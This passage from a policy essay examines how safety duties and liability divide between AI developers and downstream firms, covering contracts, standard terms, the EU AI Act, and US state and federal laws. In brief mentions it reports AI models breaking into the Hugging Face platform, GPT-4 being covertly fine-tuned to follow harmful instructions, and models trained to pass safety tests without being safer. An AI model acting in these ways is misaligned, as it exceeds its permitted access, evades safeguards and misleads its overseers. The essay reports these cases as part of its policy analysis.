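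### What a contract on measured safety could achieve

The two firms could also address the problem themselves by contract. No revenue split gives both of them the full incentive to invest in safety, but a contract that depends on measured safety can, because it can penalize a firm by more than its share of the revenue lost when safety falls short.

In the running example without liability, the developer could be paid under the contract only if its model reaches 0.5, and the downstream firm could owe a penalty if the finished product falls below 1. Any penalty above 0.0625, the downstream firm's gain from falling short, is enough. The result matches the best pair of floors but doesn't require a regulator who knows the firms' costs.

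A contract and liability solve different parts of the problem. These are the safety levels in the example with harm to outsiders:

| | Plain revenue share | Contract on measured safety |
|---|---|---|
| Firms do not pay for harm | 0.5 | 1 |
| Firms pay for all harm between them | 1 | 2 |

If a developer and a downstream firm have a contract on safety but face no liability, they agree on the level of safety that suits them and ignore harm to outsiders. If they face liability but have no such contract, each disregards the part of the damages that the other will pay. Only liability and a contract together lead to the best level of safety, because the firms then pay for all the harm and can hold each other to the work that prevents it.

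The difficulty with such a contract is measuring safety. A downstream firm that keeps the developer's share whenever a model fails the test has an incentive to report a failure, so both firms need a result that an arbitrator would accept. An unreliable test also requires larger penalties. If it catches a shortfall only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 0.25, which is the downstream firm's entire profit in the example. And if a firm knows what the test covers, it can train its model to pass without making it safer in use.

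Contracts could instead tie payments to harm, which is often easier to observe than care. But serious accidents may be rare and may happen years after the sale. De Chiara and colleagues add that the law often forbids contract terms that limit a firm's product liability. They also doubt that a court could verify whether the user had checked the AI.

### What developers' standard terms provide

Current standard terms don't look much like such a contract. The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs when a third party sues.

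| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must evaluate the model's output | The customer, who must also judge whether human review is appropriate | The customer, who is "solely responsible" |
| The developer's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
| The customer's indemnity | Claims over its own inputs or prohibited uses | Claims over its own content, prohibited uses or its own applications |
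| Limit on what either party owes the other | Fees from the previous 12 months, except under the indemnities | Payments from the previous 12 months, except under the indemnities or for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

Suppose a medical company pays a developer $60,000 a year and a court orders the company to pay an injured patient $2 million. Even if a flaw in the base model caused the injury, the contract's liability cap would generally stop the company from recovering more than $60,000 from the developer. The patient, who never signed the contract, can still sue the developer directly. But under OpenAI's terms, the medical company would have to reimburse OpenAI for a claim related to the company's application. Anthropic's customers make a narrower promise to reimburse it. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

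If these terms work as written, they return most of the cost of injuries to the downstream firm, whatever split a court chooses. In the numerical example, the firms move from the row where each pays half to the row where the downstream firm pays all. Safety stays at 1 only because the two firms have equal costs and the downstream firm can pay. If the developer could do the safety work more cheaply, the product would be less safe.

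The terms also restrict how customers use the models. Both companies can suspend a customer that breaks their usage policies, and OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its safety mitigations. OpenAI's *Service Terms*, updated in November 2026, require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify the information it provides, and forbid them from relying mainly on it for decisions about patients or using it to analyze medical images. These limits may prevent harm, but they add to the downstream firm's duties without committing the developer to a level of safety. Anthropic sets its fees in a published price list and OpenAI sets its fees in an order form, and neither agreement links fees to measured safety.

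Copyright is the main exception to this pattern. Google Cloud also covers intellectual-property claims over both its training data and the generated output, provided that customers follow responsible practices. Its *Generative AI Indemnified Services* lists the covered products, including Gemini. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that a similar pledge by Microsoft could commit it to invest more in avoiding infringement, since it would pay for its own failures.

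An indemnity for injuries could work the same way, but developers would probably limit it as they limit existing ones. Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims arising from a customer's modifications or from combining the service with other technology. Downstream firms usually do at least one of these, so an injury indemnity with the same exclusions might cover little.

### Which problems each instrument solves

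Liability gives a firm too little reason to prevent harm that it could not pay for. Suppose a company with $5 million faces a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million in harm. Halving that chance would save society $500,000 on average but save the company only $25,000. Contractual penalties have the same weakness, but a minimum safety standard avoids it if someone enforces the standard before an accident. De Chiara and colleagues likewise note that regulation in advance may be needed when firms cannot pay damages.

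Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 shows that the problem also affects larger firms. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions significant revenue struggles as well as lawsuits over the deaths of minors, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. When a downstream firm fails, victims have more reason to pursue a richer supplier, and joint and several liability lets them recover the full amount from the supplier if a court finds it liable too.

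Liability also weakens when harm is hard to trace. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI liability along value chain* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila on how hard it is to identify which mistakes led to an accident when many firms contributed to an opaque system. If victims in the example could prove their case only half the time, an even split of damages would bring safety to 0.75 instead of 1.

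Under Botero Arcila's proposal, as summarised by Mozilla (2025), firms along the chain would share liability if a victim showed fault. The law would ease or shift the burden of proof and improve access to evidence, and some cases would call for tougher rules, such as strict liability. A safety floor or a contract on measured safety avoids the need to trace an injury, but only for risks that somebody knows how to test.

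Liability is most useful where a regulator has set its standard too low. In the original example, a product floor of 0.4 backfires, but if the firms also split damages evenly, they reach a safety level of 1 and the floor no longer matters. With damages split this way, however, floors between 0.75 and 1 now backfire, because the developer has more voluntary work to withdraw. And if courts treat compliance with the floor as proof of reasonable care, a firm that meets a weak floor owes no damages under a negligence rule and loses the incentive to exceed it.

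## How current laws divide safety duties

The statutes determine whether a real safety floor is weak and which firm has to meet it. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the game is "not a measure of any existing law", but suggests that European regulators should ask how a rule for one layer of the industry affects the others. Applying the game to a law requires knowing whom the law binds, whether it sets a level of safety or only requires documents and procedures, whether it demands more than firms already do, and whether one firm may rely on the other's paperwork.

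### What the EU AI Act requires of each firm

The EU AI Act regulates most AI according to its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices and a set of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in surgery. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Under the Act, a provider puts a model or system on the market under its own name. A downstream provider, such as the company that sells the clinical summariser, builds another firm's model into its system. A deployer, such as the hospital, uses a finished system in its work. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also distinguishes fine-tuners, so a real supply chain can have more links than the one in the game.

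| Firm | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Documents for the authorities and for downstream providers, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Since August 2025 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | The above, plus testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, data governance, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness, monitoring after sale, incident reports | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
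| Deployer | Telling people about deepfakes and emotion recognition | Since August 2026 |
| Certain deployers of high-risk systems | An assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | From December 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer may contest this with the Commission. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

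None of these duties sets a numerical threshold like θ_G or θ_D. Developers of the most advanced models must mitigate systemic risks, and high-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, but the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation or accuracy is enough. Most of the other duties concern documentation and procedures.

The AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside products. A summariser that counted as a high-risk medical device would fall under the 2028 date.

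Deployers already have some duties towards the public. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, gives the example of a shop that must put up a notice because its cameras read customers' emotions to choose advertisements. Providers of systems that generate text or images must separately mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Neither the deployer nor the provider can perform the other's duty. When the high-risk rules begin, Article 26 will also require deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

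### What the developer must hand over

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer's documents to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the intended tasks, the usage policy, the number of parameters, the format of inputs and outputs, the licence and the origin of the data.

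The list does not include test results or known failures. Developers must record the results of their evaluations, but in a separate file that they give to the authorities on request. A medical company could therefore receive every item on the list without learning that the base model drops details from long documents. The company could argue that the general duty to explain limitations covers such a flaw, but a developer aiming for minimal compliance would probably start from the list. Developers of open-source models do not have to supply these documents unless the model has systemic risk.

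Providers of high-risk systems have stronger rights to information. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of such a system and the suppliers of its parts, including AI models, must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. They decide the details themselves.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that an AI developer and a deployer may have no contract with each other. If a recruitment company builds on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT, the company deals with Microsoft and may know little about the model. OpenAI may not know that anyone is using its model to rank job applicants. AI agents add to this problem because they may call on an outside search engine whose owner never learns of the connection.

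Schnurr therefore recommends that each firm obtain what it needs from its direct supplier, which would ask its own supplier. The law mostly doesn't cover these requests further up the chain. Some information, such as unfixed security flaws, is too sensitive to share with a customer. Schnurr suggests giving it to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, though Article 25 doesn't yet provide a stand-alone legal basis for either.

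Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless their own marketing or their knowledge of a customer's plans contradicts the exclusion. The aim is to keep the duties proportionate and preserve suppliers' freedom to conduct business. But a developer could use such a clause to avoid helping customers while still expecting their business. The think tank that published the paper received support or input for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in how these duties are divided. Schnurr alone is responsible for the recommendations.

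### When a change makes a firm the provider

A firm can become the provider of a high-risk AI system without building it. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, this happens when the firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk before. A staffing agency that starts ranking applicants with a general chatbot would probably become a provider under the third condition, even without changing any code.

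The original provider then legally stops being the provider of that system. It still has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the agency would have all the duties of a provider and no right under this provision to the chatbot maker's help.

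The threshold for becoming the provider of a general-purpose *model* is much higher. Under the guidelines, as the European Commission summarises them, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, which would be less than 3 × 10²³ operations here. Even above the threshold, the firm only has to document its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

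### Enforcement and compliance so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time.

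The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, promised a year of leniency to developers that followed its code of practice. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers documentation for both the authorities and downstream providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

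In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups call for evaluations, fines and removals from the market if such requests are not enough. The groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify figures such as test results. In the game, by contrast, the regulator always knows whether a firm has met its floor.

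Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, was already disappointed with incident reporting. Gao quotes him complaining that the EU learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the Hugging Face platform.

The firms that receive documentation may provide better evidence of its quality. Downstream providers can now report a developer to the AI Office for inadequate documents, and they are well placed to judge whether the documents are useful. But a small company that depends on one developer may hesitate to complain, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence of good documentation.

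National authorities will handle much of the enforcement of the high-risk rules, and many were late to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

Until December 2027, developers face the more demanding enforceable duties. In the game, a safety floor that applies only to the developer cannot backfire. But developers already know when the downstream rules will begin, and a developer can free-ride on a future rule that it expects to cover products built on its model. A model finished in the autumn of 2027 could therefore contain less safety work, even though no downstream firm would yet have to make up for it.

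### State laws in the United States

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The original law would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, and required annual impact assessments. The replacement drops both but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Unlike a duty to disclose, a duty of reasonable care resembles a safety floor, because a court can find that a firm did too little.

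Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, says that developers must give deployers technical documentation and that people can ask for an explanation of an adverse outcome.

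The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that the law makes developers and deployers liable for unlawful discrimination according to their relative fault, and that a contract cannot protect either from liability for its own violations. A developer therefore couldn't use an indemnity to pass the cost of its violations to its customer.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, apply to large developers of the most advanced models, not to the firms that build products on those models. Both laws rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most leading developers already publish such frameworks. The main change is that a company can no longer quietly stop publishing one.

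### Bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its duties depend on the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier federal draft also left out most deployers, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

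*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would largely turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

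An audit needs a standard to compare a model with. If the law sets no binding standard, an auditor may only be able to confirm that a company followed its own plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking that the government, rather than AI companies, set mandatory standards and that independent auditors check compliance.

### The laws compared

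The answers about existing practice in this table are rough judgments, because firms keep much of their safety work private.

| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Level of safety, or procedure? | More than firms already do? | Can one firm rely on the other's paperwork? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers | Documents | Probably for some developers | Downstream firms can use it, but the minimum list omits test results |
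| EU, systemic risk | Developers of the most advanced models | Procedures, and mitigation to no fixed level | Unclear | No, the developer keeps its own duty |
| EU, high-risk systems | Mainly downstream providers, and deployers | Procedures, and "appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Unclear, and likely to vary by industry | In part, but the provider must still comply itself |
| Colorado | Developers and deployers | Notices, documents and records | Unclear | Deployers receive documents, but each firm answers for its own fault |
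| California and New York | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks and incident reports | Only slightly | Not relevant, since downstream firms have no duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, by size | Audits, frameworks and reports | Partly, since audits would become mandatory | Not relevant |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Government approval | Only slightly, given current federal practice | Not relevant |
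| SAFE AI Act | Developers of advanced models | Evaluations, and possible limits on capabilities | Yes | Not relevant |

Only the EU and Colorado have rules for both developers and deployers. The other laws and bills concentrate on the largest developers, so they don't lead a developer to leave safety work to a regulated deployer. In the game, their main weakness would be a minimum safety standard too low to have any effect.

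### Where the game's floors fit

The EU's high-risk rules are the closest match to θ_D, the safety floor on the downstream firm. They apply to the finished system, and its provider has to meet them whatever the developer did. Suppose a flaw in the base model makes a recruitment company's system rank women lower than equally qualified men. The company must deal with the problem before selling the system, while the developer's duties for this kind of flaw are mainly to describe the model's limitations and cooperate. For many ordinary errors, the EU's rules are therefore closer to a floor on the downstream firm alone than to floors on both firms.

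The rules won't necessarily make such systems less safe. In the game, that happens only if the floor is slightly below what the firms would do anyway and the downstream firm would not voluntarily replace all the missing work. Nobody can check the first condition until it is clearer how strictly authorities will read words like "appropriate".

The rules on systemic risk look more like a floor on the developer alone. Developers of the most advanced models must test for and mitigate EU-wide dangers, which a recruitment company has little to do with. The game adds both firms' work into a single number, but under the Act, a developer's defence against cyberattacks doesn't make up for a biased ranking. A strict rule on one kind of harm can therefore coexist with a weak rule on the other.

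Duties that only require procedures work differently from the minimum safety levels in the game. A developer that skips a safety test doesn't oblige the deployer to keep more records, so it can't shift work to the deployer this way. Each firm pays for record-keeping however safe the product is, and the records help only if someone uses them.

Documentation can also make downstream safety work cheaper. Suppose it lowers the downstream firm's costs by a fifth in the running example (c1 = 0.8). The firm then adds about 0.31 of safety instead of 0.25, which raises the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.56. The developer's profit rises by about 0.03 and the downstream firm's by about 0.016. A developer would therefore share the information without a law if writing it up cost less than 0.03 and did not expose trade secrets or give claimants evidence against it. A legal duty makes the most difference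 where one of these obstacles would stop the developer from sharing.

### Should firms that modify models have duties of their own?

Under the Commission's one-third test, nearly all firms that modify a model escape a model provider's duties. Williams and colleagues warn that these firms could undo the safeguards a developer built to meet its obligations, which would make the rule on the developer ineffective. In one experiment they cite, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to covertly train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions.

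The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of a modification's effect. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues on techniques that improve a model after its main training. Most of those techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. A firm could therefore stay far below the Commission's threshold and still make a model much more capable, including at dangerous tasks.

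The main objection to regulating modifiers directly is their number and variety. They range from individuals and university researchers to multinationals, and a single platform hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote. Many may lack the knowledge or access to fix a flaw. A law that covered all of them would be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work, including work on safety.

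Regulators prefer to start with developers because one shared safeguard can cost less than many separate assessments. If each of the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's service in late 2023 spent €10,000 on an assessment, the total would be €180 million. If a developer instead spent €20 million on a safeguard covering all of them, the total cost would fall by €160 million, provided that the safeguard still worked after the organisations made their changes. With open weights it often would not, because the developer cannot restrict what people do with a model they have downloaded.

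Williams and colleagues conclude that developers will need a duty to reduce the risks of modification, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. They would consider direct duties for a modifier only if it has raised a risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely to, and regulating it would meaningfully reduce that risk. With a precise test, such as an amount of computing, firms can easily tell whether the law covers them, but the test goes out of date. A general test, such as having reason to believe that a change is dangerous, lasts longer but leaves small firms unsure whether they are covered. Governments could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law applies.

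Laws differ in how they treat small firms. The FRONTIER Act varies its duties by developer size, and the EU's amendment eases requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Colorado's new law has no exemption for small deployers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

Exempting a small firm spares it the fixed costs of compliance, but in the game it can also make the firm's product less safe. Suppose a developer supplies two downstream firms with the same costs and revenue as in the running example. Without rules, the developer contributes 0.5 and both products reach 0.75. If the law sets a floor of 0.9 for the larger firm's product and exempts the smaller firm, the developer cuts its contribution to 0.25, because the larger firm must supply the difference. The larger firm's product rises to 0.9, but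 the smaller firm's falls to 0.5. A floor on the shared model would protect the smaller firm's customers without adding to the firm's paperwork.

### The political case for weak rules

The game covers only how a rule changes the two firms' investments. Supporters of weak AI laws often value them for their effects on politics and on what the government knows. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* argues that mandatory tests, incident reports and whistleblower protections make the public more likely to learn of dangerous behavior before a disaster. These measures can also create the institutions that a stronger law would need. For instance, a government can't limit the training of dangerous models unless it knows who can train them.

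The post mainly calls for a ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, and argues that weak laws do little on their own to prevent human extinction. Such laws may still make politicians more willing to pass stronger ones. They may also make politicians less willing, if they decide that the existing rules are enough, which the post calls "regulation fatigue".

There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. The best study the post cites is a 1983 review of experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. The experiments had mixed results, sometimes showing the opposite effect, and none concerned legislatures.

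The same disagreement arose in October 2026 over a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation. It did not stop stronger bills from appearing. Less than two months later, members of Congress had put forward the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, both stronger than the FRONTIER Act, though Congress has passed none of these stronger bills. Colorado moved in the opposite direction, from a duty of care to a duty of disclosure, but its law was ambitious at first, so it isn't evidence of what happens after a modest law.

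A weak federal law could do more immediate damage by overriding stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states may exceed. According to its summary, the original FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of rules, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

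Weak disclosure rules could also give a regulator the information about current practice it needs to set a minimum safety standard that doesn't backfire. But a developer that expects its current practice to become the legal minimum has a reason to underreport its safety work.
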